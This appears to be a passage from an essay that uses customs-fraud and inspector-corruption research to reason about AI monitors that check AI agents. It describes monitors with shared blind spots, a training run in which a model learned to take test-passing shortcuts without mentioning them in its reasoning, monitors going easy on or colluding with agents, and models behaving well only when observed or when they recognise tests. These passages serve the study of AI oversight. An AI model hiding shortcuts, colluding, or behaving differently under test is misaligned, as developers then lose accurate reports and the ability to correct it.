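An inspection company's agent in the exporting country and a customs officer at the port have different training and may examine the same goods thousands of miles apart. Two AI developers can be separate companies and still produce similar monitors, because they may train their models on the same public text, reward them in similar ways, or train them on the output of the same older model. Separate ownership makes it harder for the companies to agree on a lie, but it doesn't remove a blind spot that both models learned from the same source.

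Shared blind spots are also hard to notice, because they make two monitors look more reliable than they are. Biologists have a simple method for estimating how many animals they have failed to count, and a developer could use it to estimate how many violations both monitors missed:

estimated total = (caught by monitor 1 × caught by monitor 2) / caught by both.

If monitor 2 catches 80 percent of the violations that monitor 1 caught, the method assumes that monitor 2 also catches 80 percent of the violations that monitor 1 missed. This assumption is reasonable only if the monitors fail independently. Suppose there are really 100 violations and each monitor catches 80.

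| | Independent failures | Partly shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both monitors | 64 | 72 |
| Caught by at least one | 96 | 88 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 89 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 4 | 1 |
| Actual number that both missed | 4 | 12 |

When the monitors' failures are partly shared, three times as many violations get past both, yet the developer's estimate of the number missed falls from four to one. The monitors also disagree less often, which could easily reassure a developer who treats agreement between two companies' models as confirmation.

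Independent evaluators can have the same problem if they rely on AI, as the Hugging Face investigators did when they used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents. Another company's model would have removed the most obvious link, but it might still have shared some of the same weaknesses.

In Gujarat, the technicians who checked the auditors took new measurements at the plant instead of rereading the auditors' reports. The nearest equivalent for an AI monitor is to check what an approved action did, for example by running the code or comparing the files before and after. The developer should do this for a random sample of the actions that both monitors approved, since neither company's model will have flagged them.

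## When checking one channel moves evasion to another

An outside inspector can report only on the goods it sees, and governments usually exempt some goods from inspection to save money. An importer may be able to keep evading tax by moving goods into an exempt category. This shift of evasion from a checked channel to an unchecked one is called displacement. It can make a reform look successful, because evasion decreases in the channel the government checks.

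### How Philippine importers got around inspection

The best evidence comes from the Philippines. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) used records of individual shipments to follow goods from one channel to another. Between November 1989 and February 1992, the country required preshipment inspection only for goods from Brunei, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. These inspections covered less than half of all imports.

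Even goods from these nine places were exempt if the importer declared the shipment at less than $5,000, so importers split large orders into small batches. If a shipment was worth slightly more than $5,000, they could also declare a lower value.

The government lowered the limit to $2,500 on 2 May 1990 and to $500 on 1 November, both times without warning. Importers adapted quickly. After the May change, fewer goods arrived in shipments declared at $2,500 to $5,000, and many more arrived in shipments declared at $500 to $2,500. After the November change, the amount arriving in the $500 to $2,500 range also fell sharply.

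Importers then had two obvious ways left to avoid inspection. They could ship goods in very small batches, each declared at less than $500, or they could use an export processing zone, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without paying duty or going through inspection. Local informants told Yang that some of the goods imported through these zones ended up on the domestic market.

The table shows how much of the country's imports, by value, arrived through each channel before and after the two changes.

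| Channel | Nine inspected origins, before | Nine inspected origins, after | Other origins, before | Other origins, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Declared at less than $500 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Sent to an export processing zone | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Goods from other origins did not need inspection in either period, so they give an idea of what would have happened without the new limits. The zones' share rose by 4.2 percentage points for the inspected origins and by 0.5 points for the others, a difference of 3.7 points. Yang's main estimate is lower, at 2.7 points, because it weights products by how much the Philippines imported before the change. On the same basis, the share declared at $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 points, and the share declared at less than $500 hardly changed.

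### Why the reform showed no net effect

The combined share of the three channels rose by about 1 point. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 1.5 points to a rise of roughly 3.5, so Yang could not establish that duty avoidance had changed. A modest fall would also fit the data, so this does not show that the reform achieved nothing. If any importers switched to a method that left no customs record, such as smuggling, avoidance would be higher than these figures show.

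Goods with higher tariffs moved more, which should not have happened if importers were only avoiding the delay of an inspection. It is harder to tell how much of the shift was illegal, though the treasury would lose the money either way. A manufacturer that had been evading duty on its materials could have relocated to a zone where it legally owed none.

Yang estimates that the lower limits cost the government a net $36.8 million in 15 months. The largest loss was $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones. But the policy would have lost money even if nobody had switched. The government collected about $21.9 million in extra duty on small shipments and paid about $28 million to inspect them, because the inspection company charged at least $225 each time, which is 45 percent of the value of a $500 shipment.

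### When it pays to switch

An evader will move to an unchecked route if it costs less than the expected penalty on the checked one. Each route's cost includes bribes and paperwork as well as the risk of punishment. The new route must also cost less than the tax it saves.

Suppose an importer saves $6,000 in tax on each container of shoes by declaring a false price. Bribes and expected penalties cost the importer $2,000 per container before inspections begin and $8,000 afterward. Another route saves the same tax without any inspection and costs $1,000 per container, plus $40,000 a year for the front company it requires.

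| Containers a year | Net gain on the old route, before inspections | Net gain on the old route, after inspections | Net gain on the unchecked route | What the importer does after inspections begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $16,000 | −$8,000 | −$20,000 | Pays the tax |
| 12 | $48,000 | −$24,000 | $20,000 | Switches |
| 30 | $120,000 | −$60,000 | $110,000 | Switches |

Before inspections, all three importers prefer the old route. Once inspections begin, the smallest becomes honest and the other two switch to another route. The government has deterred one of the three evaders, but importers now pay the full tax on only 4 of the 46 containers.

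The largest importer also moves first if enforcement tightens gradually. With *n* containers, switching pays once the old route costs more than

$1,000 + $40,000 / *n*

per container. That is about $2,300 for the importer with 30 containers and $4,300 for the one with 12. The importer with four would need a cost of $11,000, but would give up evasion long before that, at $6,000.

Yang's results fit this pattern. Products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes shifted more to the zones. For a product such as paper, a tariff 10 percentage points higher meant an extra 1.6 percent of imports moved there. The evidence on size is indirect, though, because Yang had no figures for individual importers and used each product's total imports instead.

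### How tighter checks could increase evasion

In the shoe example, importers evade the same tax on each container whichever route they use. Yang's model also lets them choose how much to evade, with a more worrying result. Let T be the tax due on all of an importer's goods and *s* the share of it that the importer evades. The net gain is

T*s* − *cs*² − F.

F is the fixed cost of the route, and *c* measures how quickly its risks and other costs grow as the importer evades more. The importer does best by evading the share

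*s* = T / (2*c*),

which gives a net gain of T² / (4*c*) − F.

Suppose T is $100,000. In thousands of dollars, the choices might be:

| | Checked route, before | Checked route, after tighter enforcement | Unchecked route |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 100 | 200 | 62.5 |
| Fixed cost | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Share of tax evaded | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Net gain | 25 | 12.5 | 20 |

The importer starts on the checked route, where the gain is highest, and evades 50 percent. When enforcement tightens, the importer pays the fixed cost of the unchecked route and evades 80 percent, because each extra dollar of evasion is less risky there. If the importer had stayed on the checked route, evasion would have fallen to 25 percent.

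This can happen only if the unchecked route is expensive to set up and cheap to use. If it were cheap to set up as well, the importer would have used it from the start. The Philippine zones were probably like this. An importer needed a licensed firm in the zone or a partner that had one, but customs had little reason to look closely at goods that owed no duty. Splitting shipments was easy to start but added packaging and freight costs every time.

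### Closing the other routes

In March 1992, the Philippines extended inspection to goods from every country. Yang reports that the programme then covered essentially all imports, which left much less room for displacement. In the first example, this is like raising the cost of the unchecked route from $1,000 to $8,000 per container, so that no importer, however large, would gain by switching.

This is a sensible inference, but Yang could not measure it, because once every country was in the programme there were no uninspected imports left for comparison. Wide coverage can also have hidden gaps. At Toamasina, insiders kept a few declarations out of the draw, and those accounted for most of the remaining loss.

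Smugglers can also evade checks by going through a corrupt inspector. Kim and Tajima (2022) argue in *Smuggling and Border Enforcement* that fences and patrols reduce smuggling only if officials at the legal crossings don't collude with smugglers. Where they do, enforcement diverts the goods without reducing the total. Closing the unofficial routes could then send more smugglers to corrupt officials. Wider coverage therefore makes the honesty of the remaining checkers more important.

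Random inspections can also remove a safe channel. The Philippines could have inspected a random tenth of shipments declared at $500 to $5,000. At $225 each, this would have cost about $2.8 million, instead of $28 million to inspect them all, and importers could no longer have relied on small shipments going unchecked. The penalty for a false declaration would have had to be much higher to make up for the much lower chance of inspection.

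### When training hides a model's shortcuts

AI developers can cause displacement while training a model. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. The model's written reasoning often mentions the shortcut, which makes the reasoning useful to a monitor.

Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

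- words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning;
- features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. Customs officials in Manila could have made the same mistake by looking only at shipments declared at $500 to $5,000.

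Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, a rise of 26 percent. A monitor that reads only the reasoning, and catches every shortcut mentioned there, would miss 112 at the start and about 459 at the end. It would be as honest and capable as before, but it would have less evidence. These totals are illustrative, because Google measured features of the solutions rather than counting every shortcut.

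Google also looked at a comparable run after making the reasoning no longer visible. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall. This comparison and Yang's are both useful because they show what happened without the new pressure. Still, the affected run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large run.

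A scoring example shows why the penalty had this effect. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 points on average and a shortcut earns 1, but the developer deducts 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, a model scores higher for honest work than for a shortcut it mentions, but it scores highest for a shortcut it doesn't mention. A larger penalty would not change this, because it would never apply to the unmentioned shortcut. The developer would have to detect shortcuts in the work itself and take away the points they earn. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

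### A shift that nobody planned

Philippine importers knew about the new limit, compared their options and paid to set up another route. A model in training does not need to do any of this to switch. In Google's run, about one shortcut in nine was already silent at the start. Those attempts avoided the penalty, so training could make silence more common even if the model had no information about the penalty.

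This shift is not collusion, because the monitor isn't hiding a violation and the model may not be trying to deceive anyone. The developer still receives a clean report on a bad action, as happens when two systems share a blind spot, but here the developer's own scoring rule created the problem.

Different remedies therefore work for importers and models. A government can sometimes deter importers by announcing a heavier penalty, because they consider it before they act. An announcement won't remove a habit that a model learned because training rewarded it. However, a developer can stop applying the penalty and retrain the model, while an importer who has paid for a front company will probably keep using it.

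How easily a model can leave things out of its reasoning may also matter, just as the cost of a new route matters to an importer. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. A high score does not show that a model hides anything, but a model that controls its reasoning better could probably learn more easily to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

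The same problem could affect the monitor's own reasoning. Suppose a developer finds a monitor writing that it should go easy on an agent, and trains it not to by penalizing such remarks. The remarks may disappear while the lenient verdicts continue, and the developer would have lost some of its best evidence of collusion. It would be safer to score the verdicts on cases where the developer knows the truth, and not to penalize the reasoning.

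Developers can also shift misconduct elsewhere after training, when they choose which actions a monitor checks. An exemption for small actions has the same weakness as the $5,000 limit if several small actions can add up to a large one. A developer that tightens one check should measure what happens in the channels it did not change, starting with a random sample of actions that no monitor normally reads. In the Philippines, growth in shipments to the zones, which inspectors never visited, revealed the problem.

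## Rewards, penalties and planted tests for the checker

When a government closes the unchecked channels, inspectors check more goods, so more depends on their honesty. The government can try to influence that honesty directly by paying inspectors enough that they fear losing the job, rewarding them for the fraud they find, or sending them false declarations of its own to see what they do.

### A job worth losing

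Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, argued for paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, reduces the argument to one equation. An inspector earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in another job. A trader offers a bribe *b*. If the inspector takes it, the government finds out with probability *p* and dismisses the inspector, who then earns only *v*. Otherwise the inspector keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty and corruption pay equally well when

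*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*),

which rearranges to

*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

The left side is the extra pay that makes the job worth keeping. For a $2,000 bribe, it comes to:

| Chance of losing the job | Extra pay needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 |
| 10% | $18,000 |
| 1% | $198,000 |

High pay is therefore a poor substitute for catching people. It works only if a corrupt inspector has a real chance of losing it.

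The extra pay is also expensive. Becker and Stigler suggested that the government could recover it by selling the job for the same amount, so that an honest inspector would earn only a normal wage overall. Olken points out that this gives the government a reason to dismiss honest workers, because it can then sell their jobs again.

The chance of getting caught may also depend on colleagues. Suppose it equals the share of inspectors who are honest. If 20 percent are corrupt, $500 in extra pay is enough to deter a $2,000 bribe, but if 80 percent are corrupt, it takes $8,000. The same salary could then sustain either an honest service or a corrupt one, and a short crackdown could have a lasting effect by moving the service from corrupt to honest.

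Evidence from public hospitals in Buenos Aires fits the wage equation fairly well. Di Tella and Schargrodsky, whose 2003 study Olken presents, compared the prices that purchasing officers paid for identical supplies. After a crackdown on corruption began in 1996, prices fell by 14.6 percent. When monitoring eased nine months later, prices rose but stayed 9.7 percent below their pre-crackdown level. Better-paid officers achieved larger price cuts only in this second phase. The likely reason is that nobody's salary was at risk before the crackdown, and fear of the auditors restrained everyone in the first phase.

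### Paying for the fraud an inspector finds

A good salary can discourage an inspector from taking a bribe, but it gives the inspector no reason to look hard for fraud. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied how to pay an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and might take a bribe. They found that a higher penalty for corruption could increase pollution.

Penalizing bribery could increase pollution, because an inspector who hopes for bribes has a reason to look for violations. Suppose a proper inspection costs the inspector $100 in effort and has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation worth a $2,000 bribe. The inspector expects $200 in bribes on average, so he does the work. If a new penalty reduces the value of each bribe to $800, he expects only $80 and skips the inspection. The factory can then pollute without paying anyone. Mookherjee and Png conclude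 that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it, but the government then needs to motivate them itself.

The obvious replacement is a reward for each violation the inspector reports. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that a larger reward reduces bribery, because the inspector loses more by staying silent, but also makes it more profitable to accuse innocent people.

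False accusations harm innocent people and also weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, the fine is $10,000 and an offender has an 11 percent chance of getting caught, so breaking the law costs $1,100 on average. If officers take bribes of $7,000 instead, the average cost falls to $770. If they can also extort $7,000 from innocent people, who each have a 3.3 percent chance of being targeted, obeying the law costs $231 on average. Breaking the law then costs only $539 more than obeying it.

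Penalising extortion may make matters worse, because an officer who can't safely take an innocent person's money may make the false accusation anyway to collect the reward. Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend a reward that balances the risk of bribery against the risk of false accusations. At a port, the right reward could be quite low, because a dishonest inspector can easily dispute an honestly declared price.

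### Hiding the inspector's reward from the trader

A government can also spend less on keeping inspectors honest by keeping their rewards secret. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes giving inspectors different rewards at random and telling each inspector only their own. The trader then has to offer a bribe without knowing how much the inspector stands to lose by taking it.

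Suppose a false price on the shoes saves the importer $6,000, but an honest report by the inspector would cost the importer $12,000 in back taxes and fines. The government later discovers half of all false reports and withholds the bonus of any inspector who filed one. If every inspector is due a $12,000 bonus, lying costs an inspector $6,000 on average. The importer would have to offer a bribe of slightly more than $6,000, which wipes out the gain from the false price.

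Now the government gives the $12,000 bonus to a random half of the inspectors and nothing to the rest. An importer who lies has two sensible offers to choose from:

| Bribe offered | Who accepts | Importer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly more than $6,000 | Every inspector | $6,000 saved − $6,000 bribe = 0 |
| A few dollars | Only inspectors without a bonus | $6,000 saved − half of $12,000 = 0 |

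Neither offer makes the lie worthwhile, yet the average bonus has fallen from $12,000 to $6,000. Spreading the bonuses over many levels instead of two would reduce the average to about $3,700. In the model, random rewards cut the cost by more than half whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from the violation.

The saving disappears if inspectors can prove what they earn, because the importer could then ask to see a payslip. It may also disappear if inspectors already differ in ways the importer can't see, such as how guilty a bribe would make them feel. More uncertainty can help the importer, depending on how these feelings vary.

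Undercover officers create a similar uncertainty. In New York's Operation Ampscam, police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors could no longer assume that a small bribe would work.

Ortner and Chassang also warn against judging a reform by how much crime inspectors report. Reports may fall because there is less crime or because more inspectors are keeping quiet. In India, reports of crimes against women rose after more women entered local government, while the crime rate itself fell. A customs director who saw fraud reports rise after a reform could cancel it just as it was beginning to work.

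### Planting a violation

A government can remove some of this uncertainty by creating violations itself. Rahman (2010) explains the idea in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Ann has no time to check his work. If she pays a flat wage, Bob can report that everything matches without counting. If she pays a bonus for finding missing money, he can always say some is missing.

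In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none.

Suppose counting costs Bob $10 in effort, and Ann takes money one night in five. She pays $52 for a correct report on those nights and $13 on the others.

| What Bob does | Average pay | Average pay minus effort |
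|---|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | $20.80 | $10.80 |
| Always reports a match without counting | $10.40 | $10.40 |
| Always reports a mismatch without counting | $10.40 | $10.40 |

Bob does slightly better by counting, even though Ann never counts the money herself. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so if Ann took money only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay about $1,040 for each correct report of it.

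Several agencies use tests of this kind. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport screeners' displays. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the guards, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who hands them in.

Customs could test an inspector's honesty by having an investigator pose as a broker and offer a bribe. The share of offers that are fake is then *p* in Becker and Stigler's equation. If the job pays $18,000 more than the alternative, faking one offer in ten is enough to deter a $2,000 bribe. An inspector who accepted 20 offers would have a 12 percent chance of avoiding every fake one.

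The tests fail if the inspector knows which offers are fake. Rahman also considers a version with two people, in which the employer secretly tells a worker to slack off and pays a monitor for noticing. The worker knows this is a test and could tell the monitor, so both could avoid their work. Rahman finds payments that remove the worker's reason to volunteer the information, but no payments between the two can stop the monitor from buying it. Ann's method is safer because she takes the money herself and nobody else knows.

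### Well-paid inspectors in Madagascar

Malagasy customs used several of the incentives these theories recommend. Inspectors earned about 21 times the country's average income per person. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) reports that inspectors also received 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issued. At Toamasina, the best performer each quarter could earn a $1,000 bonus.

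These rewards were small compared with the bribes. A 20 percent share of a $3,000 fine is $600, well below the $2,000 bribe in the shoe example. A larger fine would not solve this, because the trader would pay up to the unpaid tax plus the whole fine for the inspector's silence, while the inspector would get only a fifth of the fine for reporting. So a share of the fine can never meet Tirole's condition for outbidding a trader who can pay in cash.

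The threat of punishment was weak too. In a compulsory survey before the trial, only 6 percent of inspectors said that the service punished unethical behaviour, and 23 percent thought their colleagues acted with integrity. Customs hardly ever dismissed inspectors, even in obvious cases of corruption. A senior civil servant estimated that some inspectors made more than $200,000 a year illegally. Becker and Stigler's equation implies that deterring them would take another $200,000 in salary, even if half of the corrupt inspectors lost their jobs each year.

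Chalendard and colleagues then examined the effects of giving inspectors better information or warning them that someone would review their work. They started with the valuation reports that GasyNet, the outside contractor, wrote for about 6 percent of declarations. GasyNet chose the riskiest ones, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the reports' effect. They instead used changes in how often GasyNet wrote reports for declarations with the same risk score, at the same port and in the same month.

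They tested the other two measures in a randomised trial at eight ports from October 2018 to February 2019. Each day, a computer selected 24 high-risk declarations, and the customs service's own risk unit wrote detailed comments on most of them. Each week, it also tagged 20 to 25 declarations for later review, and the inspector could see the tag.

| | Outside valuation report | Detailed comments | Tag for later review |
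|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | +21.7 points | +3.1 points | No clear change |
| Tax collected | +5.2% | +1% | No clear change |
| Goods scanned | +10 to 13 points | +10.6 points | Increased |
| Clearance time | More than doubled | +27% | No clear change |

The results for comments and tags come from declarations without a valuation report. Inspectors normally found fraud in about 3 percent of these declarations, so the comments roughly doubled the rate. Only comments with specific facts, such as a price or an earlier shipment, led to more fraud findings and more tax. A valuation report cost about $250 and brought in about $441 in extra tax.

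Inspectors still recovered far less than they should have, judging by the reports. Importers had declared values about 37 percent below GasyNet's. When a declared value was about half of GasyNet's figure, inspectors raised it by about 22 percent if the potential tax was below $10,000, but by only about 10 percent if the tax was higher, even though an honest inspector should care more about the larger sums. The comments also seemed less effective when the potential tax was higher, but the trial was too small to be sure.

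The tags led inspectors to scan more goods, which a reviewer could easily verify, but not to find more fraud. The researchers call this box-ticking. Customs had announced no penalty for a bad review, and strikes and a presidential election made it likely that senior managers would soon be replaced. The trial also included only 196 tagged declarations without a valuation report, so it could have missed a modest effect.

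The risk unit reacted very differently. Customs staff had regarded it as dysfunctional, and it often copied GasyNet's advice or wrote nothing. During the trial, its comments more than doubled in length and improved in quality. This was partly because its staff feared losing their jobs if they did badly, so review seems to have worked on the people who expected consequences.

An experiment with village road projects in Indonesia, also in Olken's lecture, shows that corruption can persist even when an audit is certain. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced the share of road spending that went missing from 28 to 19 percent. Auditors found faults in 90 percent of villages, but most of the faults concerned paperwork and would not support a criminal charge. Project leaders' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on the projects, so some of the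 corruption probably moved to areas the auditors did not check.

### Performance contracts in Cameroon and Madagascar

Cameroon tried to make review matter by listing inspectors' results by name. When customs introduced the ASYCUDA computer system in 2007, the director general asked for a list of inspectors who were still avoiding it. A few of them were holding up 40 percent of the taxes that importers had registered but not yet paid. The director general contacted them directly, and they processed the files at once.

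The service then built 25 indicators for its offices in Douala, the main port, and managers discussed the figures every month. Cantens, Raballand and Bilangna report in *Reforming Customs by measuring performance* that tax per declaration rose by 21 percent between early 2007 and mid-2009. The effect faded as people got used to the figures, so in February 2010 the service added individual contracts with targets.

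Seventeen inspectors in the two largest offices signed contracts with targets for the speed of their work and for enforcement. According to a description published by the OECD, each target had upper and lower limits so that an inspector couldn't make up for a terrible result on one with an excellent result on another. Inspectors received their figures every ten days, and the service publicly recognised good and bad performance every three months.

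The two offices with contracts did better than those without. The World Bank's *Cameroon Increases Customs Revenues by Implementing Performance Contracts* (2010) reports $15 million in extra revenue over six months, faster clearance and fewer bad practices. However, the inspectors had volunteered, the period was short, and an earlier improvement had faded.

Madagascar adopted similar contracts at Toamasina in October 2016, initially with seven indicators. The World Bank, which supported the reform, says the contracts relied mainly on the threat of a transfer to a less lucrative post, because no affordable bonus could match the bribes. This is Becker and Stigler's idea, except that the opportunity for corruption was part of what made the job worth keeping.

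Customs revenue rose from 4.9 percent of GDP in 2014 to 5.7 percent in 2017, but it was already growing before the contracts began. The World Bank also reports that fewer inspectors demanded bribes to release cargo. A target for fast clearance should discourage this kind of coercive bribe, but it does nothing against a collusive one, because an inspector bribed to accept a false price will still clear the goods quickly. Corrupt pairings of inspectors and brokers kept increasing at Toamasina in the first year of the contracts, until an outside company took over the draw.

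Some inspectors gamed the indicators, and customs had to change them. According to the World Bank, customs based the targets on the median result over the previous two years. If most inspectors were corrupt in those years, the median reflects their corruption, and an equally corrupt inspector can meet the target.

The contracts lost most of their force after a change of government in 2019. Malagasy customs later extended them to every inspector in the country, according to its own account, *From data to decisions* (WCO News, 2026). The service now compares each inspector with others who handle similar goods and volumes. This should make it harder for a corrupt inspector to look like a top performer just by handling the most valuable shipments, but the account includes no figures on corruption.

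### What a reward means for a model

An AI monitor has no salary. The closest thing it has to a reward is the score the developer gives its verdicts in training, which is used to adjust the model to make high-scoring verdicts more likely. The model can't save or spend the score, and it usually receives none after training, so a monitor at work has nothing like a wage to lose.

Replacing a bad monitor isn't much like dismissing an inspector either. Becker and Stigler's inspector fears dismissal because the next job pays less. A model has no next job, so the threat of replacement can affect its verdicts only if it tends to act in ways that avoid replacement. Encouraging that tendency would be risky, because the monitor would then have a reason to hide its mistakes.

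These differences partly help the developer, who can try to change the monitor's preferences through training instead of outbidding a briber. But training may change the monitor's behaviour only in situations that resemble the training cases.

Polinsky and Shavell's warning about rewards applies to training scores too. A monitor that gains a point for each violation it reports, and loses nothing for a false alarm, will score best by reporting everything. Suppose instead that it loses 0.25 points for each false alarm. If the probability of a violation is *x*, reporting it earns on average

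*x* − 0.25(1 − *x*),

which is positive when *x* is above 20 percent. The developer can move this threshold by changing the penalty, but it needs harmless cases as well as violations, and it needs to know which are which.

Ortner and Chassang's secret rewards may also have a useful equivalent for AI monitors. The developer could make some monitors stricter than others and hide from the agent which one it will face, so the agent can't aim for an action just mild enough to pass. As with the payslip, this works only if the information stays secret, and an agent that learns from repeated refusals could work out how strict its monitor is.

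### Why planted tests are cheaper for AI

A planted test at a port needs real goods, a false invoice and somebody to play the broker. An AI developer can write a violation once, insert it into the record of an agent's work and show it to a monitor without carrying out the action, so thousands of tests may cost little more than the computing power.

The number of planted tests matters because serious collusion may be rare. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent planted violations, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate on violations of that kind is below 3/*n*. Three hundred tests can therefore rule out a miss rate above about 1 percent, and 3,000 can rule out one above 0.1 percent. An inspector at Toamasina handled roughly 500 declarations in half a year, so 300 tests would have been equal to more than half of that workload.

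A developer can also show the same case to many monitors, or to one monitor many times with a single detail changed. Repeating a case wouldn't work with a human inspector, who would remember the container. Suppose a developer shows a monitor the same 1,000 violations twice, in separate sessions. In the first version, a report only blocks the command, while in the second it also leads to the agent's shutdown. If the monitor catches 970 violations in the first version and 910 in the second, lack of skill probably doesn't explain the difference, because the violations are identical. The developer would have good evidence that the consequences for the agent affect the monitor's verdicts.

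Full records make such tests easier to interpret, because the developer can save the monitor's exact input and run the case again later. In Gujarat, by contrast, technicians had to return to the plant within a couple of weeks and hope that its emissions had not changed much.

The choice of planted violation determines what the test can show. Rahman notes that the employer could request something harmless, such as a change of sock colour, to avoid the loss from telling a worker to slack off. A developer could insert a harmless marker and check whether the monitor reports it. This would show whether the monitor reads the record, but not whether it would hide a serious violation for an agent. To test that, the developer would need to plant a violation the monitor might have some reason to hide.

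The tests also have to stay secret. If the agent knows which violations are planted, it could tell the monitor, as Rahman's worker could. The developer can avoid this by inserting the violation into a copy of the agent's record after the agent has finished, much as if Ann took the money herself.

### When the monitor recognises the test

Keeping planted tests secret doesn't help if they look artificial. A monitor that would hide real violations could report every planted one and get a perfect score. More tests of the same kind would only lead the developer to mistakenly trust the monitor more.

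Let *c* be the share of violations that a monitor hides when it takes the case to be real. Let *r* be the probability that it recognises a test, and *f* the probability that it mistakes a real case for a test. If it reports everything it takes to be a test, and makes no other errors, then

miss rate in tests = *c*(1 − *r*),

miss rate in real use = *c*(1 − *f*).

For a monitor that hides 20 percent of the violations it takes to be real:

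| | Misses in tests | Misses in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real cases for tests | 2% | 18% |
| Recognises 50% of tests, mistakes 50% of real cases for tests | 10% | 10% |
| Recognises 10% of tests, mistakes 10% of real cases for tests | 18% | 18% |

The tests are accurate whenever *r* and *f* are equal, even if the monitor is often suspicious. Suspicion also makes real use safer, as the middle row shows. Police departments have benefited from the same effect. Rahman cites a study of New York, where honest officers secretly joined corrupt groups as informants. There were only a few, but no officer could be sure who would keep quiet.

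Some evidence suggests that models can adjust their conduct in this way. In the 2026 peer-protection experiments, some models graded another agent honestly only when they appeared to be observed. In the replication, this behaviour became more common as one small model was trained. Both results concern signs of observation, which are not quite the same as signs of a test. They also don't show how often a working monitor recognises a planted violation, which a developer would need to know.

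A developer can estimate how easily a monitor could spot planted cases by mixing them with real ones and training a separate model to tell them apart. If that model does much better than guessing, the planted cases contain clues the developer can look for, such as every violation coming at the end of a session or involving a company with an invented name. If the model can't separate them, that is encouraging but not conclusive, since a more capable monitor may notice something it missed.

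Real work is the best source of material for planted tests. A developer testing a monitor could take a real session and change one command, so that nearly everything the monitor reads is genuine, much as Google sets its sabotage tests in real research code. The change still has to fit the rest of the session, because an agent that spends three hours fixing a web page and then copies a password file would look odd to anyone.

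### Learning only the violations that someone caught

Developers will want to train a monitor on the violations they find, which have reliable labels but are limited to those that some person or monitor could already catch.

Suppose agents commit 1,000 violations, 700 fairly obvious and 300 well hidden. Earlier monitors caught only the obvious kind. A new monitor trained on those cases catches 98 percent of the obvious violations and 10 percent of the hidden ones. It scores 98 percent on a test drawn from past catches, but in real use it catches 716 of the 1,000, or about 72 percent.

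The training can make the monitor worse at finding hidden violations. If the developer labels every approved action as harmless, each violation that an earlier monitor missed becomes an example of a correct approval. The new monitor could then learn to approve the same violations as a colluding earlier one, without any contact between the two. Customs would have the same problem if it trained a risk model on fraud records from Toamasina, because the inspectors who wrote those records left out the fraud they were paid to ignore.

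Planted violations help because the developer knows they are violations without relying on an earlier monitor. But if the developer trains the monitor on them too, the monitor may learn what planted violations look like instead of what makes an action dangerous. It would then report planted violations and miss real ones. Its behaviour would look exactly like that of a monitor that recognises tests and deliberately behaves well in them, even though it isn't hiding anything.

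The developer should keep some tests out of training, and these should differ in kind from the training cases. If the monitor trains on cases of deleted files and leaked passwords, the reserved tests might involve falsified results or weakened security settings. A separate team should write them, because the people who wrote the training cases will tend to repeat their own ideas. Once the developer uses a reserved test to correct the monitor, that test becomes a training case, and the team has to write a new one.
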